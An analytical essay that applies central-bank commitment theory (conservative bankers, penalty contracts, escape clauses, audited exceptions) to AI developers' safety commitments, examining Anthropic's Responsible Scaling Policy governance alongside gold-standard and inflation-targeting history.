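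Later work has looked at political pressure on central banks instead of their statutes. Carola Binder (2018) found that about one central bank in ten faces such pressure, and that inflation is higher and more persistent where this happens. Thomas Drechsel (2024) used archives to count meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and took Richard Nixon's campaign for easier money before the 1972 election as his model of political pressure. He estimated that such pressure raises prices strongly and for years, with little benefit to output. His approach avoids much of Posen's objection because the country and its laws stay largely the same while the pressure varies, but it relies heavily on one president. Overall, the evidence supports insulating the decision-maker from pressure, but gives less support to relying on a statute alone to do so.

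### Who can refuse at Anthropic

An AI developer's equivalent of Rogoff's banker would be someone inside the company who cares more about safety than its managers do, has the authority to stop a launch, and keeps the job afterwards. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the committee's concerns were met. Anthropic has published its arrangements in more detail.

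The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff who carries out the RSP, interprets it and approves decisions to develop or release models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose most of its directors. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic divides the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who must agree | Who is only consulted or told |
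|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, told afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from other developers' models | Board and Trust as well | |
| A change to the RSP | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Trust, consulted |
| The choice of outside reviewers | Trust | Board, consulted |

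The officer has the authority closest to that of Rogoff's central banker but the least job security. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could promise to get the board's approval before releasing any model above a given capability. This would be easy to do and would at least give people who work elsewhere a say in the decision.

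The second row is the strongest check in the table, because a rival's recklessness is the most tempting reason to go ahead. But no one is assigned to decide when that argument plays "a major role". If the two executives conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the argument or the extra approvals. The board could also delete the requirement after consulting the Trust, whose members could object to the amendment but not block it.

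The trustees can change the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the share listing, the Trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner puts that at four of the seven, with additional approval needed for one of the seats. This is a real power to refuse, but it is slow and drastic, and it depends on the trustees using it. In early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie, so the Trust's directors were not a majority during those months.

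The listing gave the founders more weight without taking the Trust's seats. A single share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this arrangement lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days. New investors therefore can't vote out a management that pauses, and the large suppliers that bought shares in November got no general vote. Going public did not hand control of the RSP to the stock market, although investors can still put pressure on management by selling their shares, and suppliers can do so through their contracts.

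It did make the founders harder to overrule. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together override the Trust. Employees have a special class of share that votes only on certain limited matters, so much depends on how they would vote in a dispute. The only large example, at OpenAI, is discouraging for a guardian such as the Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the board's nominations committee. The existing trustees choose new trustees, and that committee gets advance notice of them. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, but the RSP gives that committee no vote of its own.

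In Rogoff's model, independence only protects the central banker's judgement, and the benefit comes from the banker's unusual dislike of inflation. By the same logic, the trustees' preferences matter as well as their independence. Ben Bernanke, who became a trustee in June 2026 and chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, has more experience than almost anyone of making unpopular decisions at a distance from politics. However, Anthropic presented him in its announcement mainly as an expert on AI's economic effects, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without shares have no personal stake in the revenue from a risky release (the g of the earlier model), which is a substantial improvement on most directors. It is unknown whether they would weigh catastrophic risk more heavily than the founders do.

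The trustees may also consider a launch outside their remit. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the Trust existed for extreme events. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents deny the Trust authority over either. Releasing a model that may have crossed a threshold is a commercial decision that could quickly turn out to be an extreme event. Someone has to tell the trustees which it is, and for an ordinary Risk Report they hear after the executives have decided.

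### Penalties that leave the decision alone

Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) offers a way to avoid Rogoff's loss of flexibility. The government keeps a banker with ordinary preferences and charges that banker t for each unit of inflation. The bank then chooses

π = (πᵉ + k − t − e)/2

and if people are right on average, they expect k − t. Set t equal to k and average inflation is zero, while the response to shocks is still −e/2. This is the ideal rule, reached by someone with full discretion. It works because the temptation pushes equally hard in every state of the world, so a flat charge can cancel it without interfering with anything else.

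*Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, by Lars Svensson, showed that an inflation target can replace the fine. If a bank predictably overshoots by 2, a target of −2 will lead it to deliver zero on average and still respond properly to shocks. Developers' safety margins are similar. Anthropic's first RSP set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its tests and the dangerous level. It was meant to allow for measurement error, but a buffer also absorbs some predictable overrunning. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could yet calculate how large the buffer should be.

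A flat penalty works badly when the temptation varies. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood studied an economy in which wage-setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign contracts, so the inflation bias changes from period to period. Appointing a stricter central banker is then worthwhile even if the government can also use contracts and targets. Developers are surely in a similar position, because the temptation to launch depends on what a rival released last week, and no one can write that into a pay agreement two years ahead. A guardian who gives safety more weight will partly resist both large and small temptations.

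McCallum's more basic objection was that a contract only relocates the problem, because someone has to enforce the fine, and a government that wanted the extra output will not be eager to punish the central bank for providing it. A developer's board would be similarly reluctant to fine an executive whose early launch had just doubled revenue.

Even a willing board would probably set the penalty too low. A penalty of t reduces a developer's average departure from k + g to k + g − t, so a penalty of k + g would remove both the temptation, k, and the conflict of interest, g. Shareholders benefit from being believed, so they would agree to a penalty that cancels k, but they would not want it to cancel g as well, because g is their own revenue. Someone outside the company has to impose the rest of the penalty.

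A bonus would look small beside what Anthropic's co-founders could gain from a launch. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. A launch that raised the price by a tenth would add about $2 billion to each holding. Every co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, which would leave each with some $400 million of that gain. Pay could more easily influence ordinary managers. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security, and a developer could similarly tie pay to progress on safeguards.

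The company would have to choose carefully what to pay for. If executives lose money whenever a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, they have a reason not to find that it has crossed. GovAI reports that Anthropic acknowledged a similar incentive in its own earlier policy, even without bonuses, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly measures. Paying for finished work avoids this problem but can reward the wrong work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its published safety goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Managers paid by results would have earned their bonus for both, although neither goal required them to hold back a model.

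## How an escape clause can preserve a rule

A flat-rate penalty on a central bank rises with each extra unit of inflation. An escape clause can instead impose no penalty while the bank keeps the rule and a fixed penalty when it overrides the rule, however far it departs.

Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered what a central bank should do when nobody knows exactly how the economy works or how likely each kind of shock is. Nobody can then write the ideal rule, because it would have to prescribe a response to every shock, including some that have hardly ever happened. The bank could wait until it had seen enough of these rare shocks to work out the right response, but waiting is harmful during a crisis. Flood and Isard favoured combining a simple rule that outsiders can verify with discretion for the rare cases.

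Something has to stop the bank from treating every year as a rare case, and a fixed penalty for overriding the rule can do this. The penalty might be a humiliating appearance before parliament, a lost election or a lost job. It has to be large enough that the bank won't override the rule just to give in to the usual temptation, but small enough that the bank will still override it in an emergency.

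### A rule with rare, large shocks

This example uses the inflation model again, with k (the temptation) set to 2. The shock e is zero in nine years out of ten. In one year in twenty a disaster lowers output by 6, and in another one in twenty good luck raises it by 6. The variance of the shock is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, and the earlier formulas give an expected loss of 3.8 under a rigid rule of zero inflation, 4.9 under discretion and 2.9 under the ideal rule.

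Now let the bank keep inflation at zero in ordinary years and choose freely after either extreme shock. When it chooses freely it sets inflation at (πᵉ + 2 − e)/2, as before. That is (πᵉ + 8)/2 after the disaster and (πᵉ − 4)/2 after the good luck. People expect the average:

πᵉ = 0.05 × (πᵉ + 8)/2 + 0.05 × (πᵉ − 4)/2 = 0.05πᵉ + 0.1

Expected inflation is therefore 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105.

Let D = πᵉ + 2 − e, the amount by which output would fall short of the bank's target if inflation were zero. Under the rule, the bank accepts the whole shortfall, and the loss is ½D². When the bank chooses freely, it sets inflation at D/2, which halves the shortfall and reduces the loss to ¼D².

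| Shock | Probability | D | Inflation | Loss | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.11 | 0 | 2.22 | 1.99 |
| −6 | 0.05 | 8.11 | 4.05 | 16.42 | 0.82 |
| +6 | 0.05 | −3.89 | −1.95 | 3.79 | 0.19 |

The total is about 3.0, so the clause captures most of the ideal rule's advantage over the rigid one without anyone having to list the disasters in advance. The remaining shortfall comes mostly from the temptation to inflate, which persists in an emergency. The ideal response to the disaster is inflation of 3, but the bank chooses 4.05.

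The result depends on shocks being rare and large. If the same variance came from a shock of about 1.9 in either direction every year, there would be no ordinary years in which to apply the rule.

### What an override should cost

An override reduces the bank's loss from ½D² to ¼D², a gain of ¼D². With expected inflation at 0.105, that gain is 1.1 in an ordinary year, 3.8 after the good luck and 16.4 after the disaster. The bank will therefore override the rule after both extreme shocks and never in ordinary times if an override costs it between about 1.1 and 3.8 and people expect it to behave this way.

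| Override cost | When the bank overrides | Expected inflation | Expected loss before the override cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every year | 2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | After either extreme shock | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 6 | Only after the disaster | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| 20 | Never | 0 | 3.8 |

If the penalty for overriding the rule is 0.5, the clause is useless. The bank overrides in an ordinary year, people come to expect it, and the economy ends up where discretion would have left it, except that the bank also incurs the penalty every year. If the penalty is 20, the clause has no practical effect.

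At a cost of 6, the bank still responds to the disaster but no longer to the good luck, because it wanted high output anyway and so gains less from responding to it. Losing the response to good luck hardly matters for an AI developer. In the translation used earlier, a positive shock is a reason to be *more* careful than the developer promised. The developer needs an exemption only for going ahead, so a fairly high cost for going ahead removes little useful flexibility.

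If society as a whole bears the override cost, that cost adds to the total loss. A cost of 2 averages 0.2 a year, which raises the total from 3.0 to 3.2. It is better for the policymaker to bear the cost personally. Maurice Obstfeld gave the example of a salary cut, with the money going into the government's budget.

A policymaker that sets its own penalty for breaking a commitment will probably set it low, and the same is true of an AI developer that writes its own exemption. Stronger commitments carry larger penalties, which Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, call a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments about their currencies.

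### A guardian who bends

Susanne Lohmann (1992) combined the override with Rogoff's strict central banker. The government can overrule the banker, but it suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary times the banker can ignore the government. After an extreme shock, the banker knows that the government would accept the loss and step in, so the banker loosens policy just enough that overruling is no longer worth the loss.

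Suppose the banker cares only about inflation and the government's override cost is 2. In ordinary years inflation is zero. After the disaster the banker allows inflation of about 2.6. The government would prefer 4.05, but the gain from moving to 4.05 is exactly 2, which only equals the override cost. The government therefore never overrides the banker, and the expected loss is 3.2. Lohmann found that the government does better when it can choose both the banker's preferences and the override cost than when it can never override the banker.

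The government's power has an effect even when the government doesn't use it, so outsiders can't easily judge such an arrangement. If a company's board has never overruled its safety officer, the officer may have stood firm every time or given way each time just before the board would have acted.

### What a price cannot tell

If breaking the rule carries a fixed penalty, outsiders don't have to see the shock. When the bank breaks the rule, they learn that it wanted to do so badly enough to accept the penalty, and if the temptation is the same every year, only a large shock can explain that.

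But if the temptation unexpectedly doubles to 4 for one year, with no shock, an override is worth 4.2 to the bank. That is more than it is worth after the good luck and more than any price between 1.1 and 3.8, so the bank pays and inflates without an emergency. A developer's temptation surely varies at least this much, since it moves with its rivals' releases. A higher price helps, but a large enough gain will exceed any price low enough to allow overrides in an emergency. Somebody therefore has to look at the facts to tell an emergency from an unusually valuable opportunity.

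### When only the policymaker sees the shock

Canzoneri (1984), *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, considers a central bank with its own forecast, which the public can't check. When inflation is high, the public therefore can't tell whether the bank made an honest mistake or cheated.

The public can keep a central bank honest by withdrawing its trust for a time whenever inflation passes a certain level. But bad luck will sometimes push inflation past that level even when the bank is honest, and the public then has to punish the bank while believing it did nothing wrong. If people forgave the bank whenever it was probably innocent, it could cheat and rely on their forgiveness. Outsiders who distrust every AI developer that revises a threshold just before a launch are in a similar position. They will be unfair to some honest developers, and that unfairness is part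 of what deters dishonest ones.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, looked for the best arrangement when the central bank has private information. They considered arrangements of any kind, including complicated ones in which the bank's current discretion depends on its past behaviour. Under their assumptions, the best was simply a legislated cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it.

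The bank may exaggerate its need for inflation but has no motive to understate it, so freedom below the cap is fairly safe. The cap should be lower when the temptation to inflate is stronger relative to the importance of the bank's private information. If the temptation is severe and the information unimportant, the bank should have no discretion at all.

AI developers know things about their models that nobody else knows, which is a reason to leave them some flexibility. But as the commercial stakes rise, the best amount of flexibility shrinks unless this private knowledge becomes more important at the same rate. It may do so, since more capable models are also harder to assess from outside, but anyone arguing for flexibility on this basis has to show that it does, not just that developers know more.

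Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, found a rule of the same form in a problem with only one person. Someone planning her savings knows that she may later have good reason to spend more, such as a broken boiler, but also that she will be tempted to spend more without one. She can restrict her later choices now, and the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings, which caps her spending.

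However, *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) points out that when only two situations are possible, the best plan may include "money-burning", or deliberate waste. The saver might let herself withdraw extra money only if she also throws some away. This may be worth doing if her boiler is broken, but may not be otherwise. The waste serves as an override cost, and it can be worth having even though the money benefits nobody.

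In the inflation example, capping inflation at zero but leaving the bank free below the cap gives an expected loss of 3.4. This is lower than under the rigid rule because the bank can respond to good luck. But nearly half of the loss comes from the one year in twenty when disaster strikes and the cap prevents the bank from responding. The bank could be allowed to exceed the cap in those years if someone could confirm that the disaster was real.

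### Free choice up to a limit, and an audit beyond it

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added this check. In their model, a principal leaves a spending decision to an agent who knows more about what is needed but always wants to spend more than the principal would. The principal might be a company's headquarters, and the agent the manager of one of its divisions. Headquarters can't use payments to make the manager honest, but it can learn the truth exactly by auditing her, at a fixed cost that she may partly bear.

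Without audits, the best rule under fairly general conditions is again a limit, with the manager free to choose any budget below it. Headquarters would do worse if it allowed low and high budgets but forbade a range in the middle. The aim would be to reserve the high budgets for managers with very large needs, but managers with moderately high needs would choose them too and overspend.

If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is what Halac and Yared call a threshold with an escape clause. Suppose the manager can spend up to $10 million without explanation. If she needs more, she can request an audit. If the audit confirms that the right budget is at least, say, $11 million, she gets the right budget. If the right budget turns out to be $10.5 million, headquarters punishes her for asking, perhaps with a smaller budget than she could have had without an audit. A manager who needs $10.5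 million therefore makes do with $10 million, and headquarters accepts this because an audit would cost more than the extra half million is worth.

The verified exception allows less discretion than the priced override. Once a bank accepts the penalty for overriding the rule, it can do whatever it likes, including the part of its policy that comes only from temptation. The manager who passes an audit gets the budget headquarters would have chosen, not the larger one she wanted.

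Auditing large requests lets headquarters give a better budget to managers with large needs. It also prevents managers with small needs from claiming large ones, even if those managers are never audited. But auditing everyone is never best, however cheap audits become, because headquarters can always offer a modest budget without an audit, and managers with the most modest needs will take it.

In the inflation example, the same idea means capping inflation at zero, leaving the bank free to go lower, and letting it set inflation at 3, the ideal response, if an auditor confirms a disaster. The expected loss falls from 3.4 to about 2.95, very close to the ideal rule's 2.9. Because the audit happens only once in twenty years, it is worthwhile even if it adds almost 9 to the loss in that year, compared with an average loss of 4.9 under discretion.

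Halac and Yared show that when audits cost more, it may be best for headquarters to audit only middling requests and approve the largest ones without an audit. This saves on audits, and managers with small needs still can't claim a middling budget without being found out. But to stop audited managers from claiming a very large need instead, headquarters has to give some of them more than the audit showed they needed and tolerate overspending by managers with larger needs.

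Few organisations could stick to this complicated scheme, because once an audit has established the right budget, headquarters will want to grant exactly that. Halac and Yared find that if headquarters can't commit in advance to making a bad decision after an audit, the scheme no longer works, and a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worth having. This is probably their more useful result for AI, because regulators and boards are free to change their minds.

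But the same weakness also encourages trivial requests. If headquarters can't bring itself to impose an inefficient punishment, it will give the manager who needs $10.5 million exactly $10.5 million. She then has nothing to fear from asking, so she will ask for every trivial excess unless she bears part of the cost of the audit. An outside body that reviews developers' requests for exemptions, and is too reasonable to penalise weak ones, should therefore expect many of them unless the developer pays for the review or loses time while it runs.

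An audit of this kind checks only whether the manager's need is real, so a manager with a real need gets her money whatever her motive, even greed. In the earlier invented case of the biology threshold, even if the test questions really had leaked, no outsider could tell whether the developer would have launched without the leak. Outsiders don't need to know this when the threshold has an escape clause.

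More importantly, Halac and Yared assume a perfect audit. An accountant checking a budget can come close to that, but Anthropic's biology tests fell far short, leaving the company unable to show either that its model was safe or that it was dangerous. Where an audit can't settle the question, their economic model gives no reason to grant the exception, and the limit alone has to constrain the developer.

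### How hard to check, and when

Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, asked how checking should change over time when an agent whose request fails can come back with another. The agent finds one project in each period, sees whether it is good or bad, and wants a project to go ahead either way. The principal wants a good one and can pay to verify any claim. Their main example is a chief executive who keeps proposing takeovers to a board.

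When there is plenty of time and verification takes few resources, the board should check claims at random, less and less often, until a deadline at which it accepts whatever is on offer. An executive caught lying loses every future chance. Those chances become more valuable as the deadline approaches, so a smaller risk of being caught is enough to keep the executive honest.

The answer can reverse when time is short and a bad project is worse than none. The prospect of future approval provides some of the discipline early on, but this effect fades as opportunities run out, so the board has to check more often and may have to verify the last claim with certainty. With only one period, the arrangement is essentially Halac and Yared's escape clause.

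Threshold commitments look more like the short case. A developer may face only a few such decisions, an unsafe release can be much worse than no release, and no sensible regulator would promise to accept whatever model is submitted after a certain date. If so, reviewers should become stricter, not more lenient, after a developer's first few honest claims.

### Exits that people bring about by expecting them

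All of the good results from an override that carries a penalty depended on people expecting the bank to use it only in emergencies. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) showed what can happen when people don't expect this.

With the override cost again at 2, the bank keeps the rule in an ordinary year if people expect inflation of 0.105, because giving in is worth only 1.1 to it. If they expect inflation of 2.1, wages are high, and zero inflation would leave output 4.1 short of its target. Giving in is then worth 4.2, which exceeds the override cost, so the bank produces the inflation people expected.

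These expectations are as rational as the good ones, because the bank overrides the rule in every ordinary year and after every disaster, and average inflation is the 2.1 that people expected. The expected loss is 5.1 before the override cost, which is worse than the rigid rule's 3.8. It is also slightly worse than the loss under discretion, because after the good luck the override cost exceeds the gain from overriding the rule, so the bank leaves inflation higher than it would have chosen.

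The bank, the economy and the clause are the same in both outcomes. The bad outcome is possible at any override cost between about 0.9 and 4.2, which includes the entire range that seemed to work.

Obstfeld wrote about the European Monetary System, in which countries fixed their exchange rates but could change them under stress, at some political penalty. Devaluing a currency raises prices at home, so here it takes the place of surprise inflation. Obstfeld asked whether a penalty of the right size would make governments devalue only when they should, and concluded that it was "necessary, but not sufficient".

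The paper works through four numerical cases. With a weak temptation and a government that strongly dislikes inflation, the good outcome is the only one possible. In the second case, the government is much more willing to use inflation to reduce unemployment, and there are two possible outcomes, both better than a permanently fixed exchange rate. A stronger temptation makes the worse outcome inferior to a fixed rate. The chance of devaluation in any period is then 45% in the worse outcome, compared with 13.5% in the good one.

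The fourth case has the same strong temptation but a government somewhat less willing to inflate. It has three possible outcomes, two of them worse than a permanently fixed rate, although one would expect less willingness to inflate to help. Obstfeld measured each outcome by how much larger the shocks would have to be to make a government with perfect commitment equally badly off. The figure is 87% in the good outcome, compared with 100% under a permanently fixed rate. In the other two it is 240% and 329%. In the 329% outcome, people expect devaluation so strongly that it nearly always happens.

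Expecting a government to use its escape clause does damage even in years when it doesn't. If unions settle for high wages because they expect a devaluation and the government then holds the exchange rate, employers are left with labour they can't afford, and unemployment rises. Obstfeld thought this probably happened in Italy at the end of the 1980s. An observer who counted devaluations would have concluded that the commitment was holding. Obstfeld later argued that an arbitrary shift in expectations can make even a fairly credible exchange rate fragile.

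If a developer's promise has an exception for emergencies, its staff could produce the same loop. When engineers expect the company to keep the promise, the safeguard is only two weeks from ready when the model arrives, and invoking the clause isn't worth the embarrassment. When they expect the company to find an emergency, the safeguard is still eight months away, which is too long for the company to wait, so it invokes the clause. Rivals can also produce the loop if the clause depends on what they do.

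In the inflation example, two changes remove the bad outcome. The first makes the rule a cap, so that the bank faces a penalty for inflation above zero but not below it. The second raises the penalty for an override to 6. Even if people expected inflation of 2, giving in would be worth only 4 in an ordinary year, less than the penalty, so the bank would refuse and the expectation could not last. An override after the disaster is still worth 16, so the bank still overrides and accepts the penalty. The expected loss, not counting the penalty, is 3.0, as before, and this is now the only outcome that rational expectations allow. The penalty in an escape clause therefore needs to be well above what seems enough to deter ordinary temptation, because it also has to work when everyone expects it to fail.

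Lohmann's arrangement also avoids the bad outcome in this example. Her banker gives way gradually as the pressure rises, so a small change in what people expect can't cause a sudden jump in inflation.

Choosing the right penalty for using the clause requires knowing how strong the temptation (k) is, and Obstfeld considered uncertainty about such things the most obvious practical obstacle to these schemes. If k is 4 rather than 2, a penalty of 6 will still work while people trust the bank, so it may look well chosen for years. But it won't rule out the bad outcome, because that would take a penalty of nearly 16.

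## What happened when central banks and governments used escape clauses

Governments used escape clauses long before economists modelled them. Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that in the leading countries this promise had one well-understood exception. In a major war, a government could stop paying out gold, print money and borrow, as long as it resumed paying out gold at the old price afterwards.

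The old price mattered because people who lent to a government in wartime lent paper money and hoped to be repaid in gold. After the war, the government already had their money and could save a great deal by returning to gold with a devalued currency. Lenders who expected this would have charged more interest during the war, when the government most needed to borrow.

In Bordo and Kydland's version of the rule, a government stops gold payments when a war begins and resumes them a fixed time after it ends. This delay is the same for every war, and a government that extends it is using discretion, however good its reasons.

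### Leaving gold and going back

Britain kept the price of gold at about £3.85 an ounce from 1717 to 1931, with two interruptions. The first began on February 26, 1797, when a French invasion seemed possible and a run on the country banks had drained the Bank of England's reserves. The government let the Bank stop redeeming its notes. The suspension lasted 24 years, though people had expected it to last a few months.

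Anyone could see that Britain was at war, but nobody had set a date for returning to gold. The Bullion Report of 1810 recommended returning within two years, but the government refused to do so in wartime. The war ended in 1815, but plans to resume payments in 1816 and 1818 both lapsed because the Bank of England asked for more time, citing unfavourable exchange rates. In July 1819 Parliament passed a timetable for payments to begin in stages in 1820, with full redemption by May 1823. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers opposed the return because falling prices hurt them, but Britain was fully back on gold in 1821.

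Bordo and Kydland class the postponements after 1815 as discretion and accept that each one gave people reason to doubt that Britain would ever return to gold. They give more weight to the fact that it did. That judgement is easier to make afterwards, because in 1818 a late return and a quiet abandonment would have looked the same. But there is some evidence that the promise restrained the government even while it was suspended. Britain spread the burden of wartime taxes over many years, but it did not rely on printing money in the same steady way. A government with no plan to return to gold would probably have done so.

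The Bank of England also had a smaller exception for banking panics. In 1847, 1857 and 1866 it could issue more notes than its gold reserves normally allowed, while still redeeming them for gold. Each time it withdrew the extra notes soon afterwards.

Britain stopped paying out gold again during the First World War. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the return of 1821 may have helped Britain finance even more of this war with debt and paper money, because lenders had seen the promise kept before. Britain kept its promise again by returning at the old price in 1925, but that doesn't make the return good policy. It followed a painful fall in prices that John Maynard Keynes had opposed, and Britain left gold for good six years later.

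The United States came closer to breaking its promise. During the Civil War it issued paper "greenbacks" without saying when people could exchange them for gold. Congress began withdrawing them in 1866, then stopped in 1868 because falling prices had caused an outcry. In 1875 it passed, by a single vote, a law that set January 1, 1879 as the date when exchange would begin.

Bond prices give a rare measure of what investors believed during those years. Some government bonds paid in gold and others in greenbacks. Investors who expected greenbacks to regain their old value would accept a lower interest rate on the greenback bonds, so the gap between the two rates indicates how large a rise they expected. Charles Calomiris, whose work Bordo and Kydland report, compared this expected rise with the actual one for each half-year from 1869 to 1878. The errors were mostly close to zero. The two large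 ones were 1.53 in early 1869, when Congress guaranteed that bondholders would get gold, and −1.46 in early 1876, before an election in which one candidate opposed the return to gold. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because investors had money at stake. It also shows that they treated the promise as a political question that an election could reopen.

In an earlier American episode, Congress adjusted the rule itself. In 1792 it valued gold at 15 times its weight in silver, but the market ratio soon moved to about 15½. Changing the legal ratio to 15½ would have looked like a response to new information. In 1834 Congress instead chose 16, which overvalued gold, at the urging of gold-producing states. One historian also saw the change as an attempt to discredit the Second Bank of the United States by replacing its notes with gold coins. Bordo and Kydland conclude from such cases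 that if people accept that new information explains an adjustment, they behave as though the adjusted rule had applied from the start. The more they suspect an excuse, the more they revise their expectations of what the government will do next.

### Excusing a miss in New Zealand and the Czech Republic

New Zealand gave its central bank an inflation target with written exceptions in March 1990. The finance minister and the bank's governor agreed that inflation should be between 0 and 2% by the end of 1992. Their agreement, which appeared in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), specified the events that would lead them to renegotiate the target:

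- any change in the goods and services tax, or a change in other indirect taxes that moved prices by at least half a percentage point within a year
- a significant change in export or import prices
- a crisis such as a natural disaster or a livestock disease
- a gap of at least half a point between the official price index and a second index that treated housing costs differently

For taxes, trade prices and disasters, the bank had to give the minister a written estimate of the direct effect on prices, and any new target was due within 30 days. Reputable outsiders had to be able to verify the second index.

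The exception covered only the direct effect. If a tax increase added one point to prices, the bank could allow that rise, but it could not accommodate the wage claims that followed. The two men also explicitly ruled out wage and profit increases as grounds for renegotiating the agreement. These foreseeable pressures are the ones that most tempt a central bank to let inflation rise.

This careful drafting could not stop the parties from replacing the whole agreement. In February 1991 the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991) carried a new version, in which a newly elected government gave the bank an extra year to meet its target. An election was not one of the listed shocks. Inflation was nevertheless within the range by the end of 1991.

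Later versions relied less on fixed procedures. By 1997 the target range was 0 to 3%, and a listed shock could now take inflation outside it without a new target, but the bank was to be "fully accountable" for how it handled the effects (New Zealand Gazette, 1997). In 2002 the list became a set of examples, and the target became medium-term. Perhaps the bank had earned enough trust to need less detail, or perhaps the rule was slowly loosening. We can't tell which from the low inflation of those years, because inflation was low in many countries.

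The Czech National Bank wrote a similar list in 1998 and extended it in 2001. Its *Escape clauses pertaining to the new inflation target* covers commodity prices, harvests, natural disasters, indirect taxes, large changes in regulated prices, and exchange rate swings unrelated to the domestic economy or the bank's own policy. The bank decides, without needing anyone's approval, whether one of these explains a deviation from the target. It must then explain its decision in its minutes, press conferences and inflation reports.

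Taxes are the easiest item to check because the government sets them and anyone can estimate how much a higher cigarette duty adds to prices. The Czech National Bank's *The application of escape clauses to indirect tax changes* gives an example in which cigarette duty would add 0.7 percentage points to inflation. Ignoring that direct effect lowered the interest rate implied by the bank's forecast by about 0.3 points. The exchange-rate item is much harder to check because the bank must judge whether its own policy caused the swing.

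The Czech central bank often missed its targets, but mostly because inflation was too low. Holub and Hurník (2008), in *Ten Years of Czech Inflation Targeting*, link two long periods of low inflation to sharp rises in the currency, and conclude that the targets anchored people's expectations despite the misses. Smidkova and Bulir (2008) consider other possible causes, including biased forecasts and faulty decision-making. Since inflation was mostly below target when the bank missed, these years are a poor test of whether a bank will abuse an exception to let inflation rise.

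A harder test came when inflation stayed above target from mid-2021 to the end of 2023. Households' expectations for the next 12 months rose sharply, while financial markets' expectations for three years ahead remained anchored, according to Monetary Frameworks' *Czech Republic*. The longer horizon is the better guide to credibility, because a household that expects high inflation next year may just be responding to high inflation now.

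### Explaining a miss in Britain

If UK inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, whatever the cause, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor, the finance minister. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* says the letter must explain why inflation moved, what the Bank is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, what trade-off the Bank has made between inflation and output, and how this fits the government's objectives. If inflation is still more than a point off target after three months, the governor must write again.

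The Bank can't dispute the official figure that triggers a letter, but it has much more freedom over policy. Under the instructions the chancellor renewed in October 2026, it may let inflation miss its target temporarily after a shock if correcting the deviation quickly would make output too volatile (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*, 2026). There is no list of qualifying shocks and no penalty for a poor explanation.

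The system began in 1997, and the first letter came in April 2007, when inflation was 3.1%. According to the IEA's *Has the Bank of England lost credibility?* (2017), people initially thought having to write one might be rather serious. The embarrassment had faded by the second letter, in June 2008. Warner (2008), in *Bank vows to bring inflation under control*, found the governor and the chancellor "in complete harmony" that the causes were beyond their control and that they would carry on as before.

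Lists from the Bank of England and the Treasury show about 43 exchanges of letters by September 2026. Eleven of these, in 2015, 2016 and 2020, explained inflation that was too low. The longest run began in September 2021. In March 2023, with inflation at 10.4%, the chancellor called his reply part of the "seventh consecutive exchange" (Energy EXCH, *Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor*, 2023). Four more followed, the last in March 2024. Inflation had peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. It fell to 1.7% by September 2024 but rose to 3.8% in the summer of 2025, according to the governor's annual report (Bailey, 2026).

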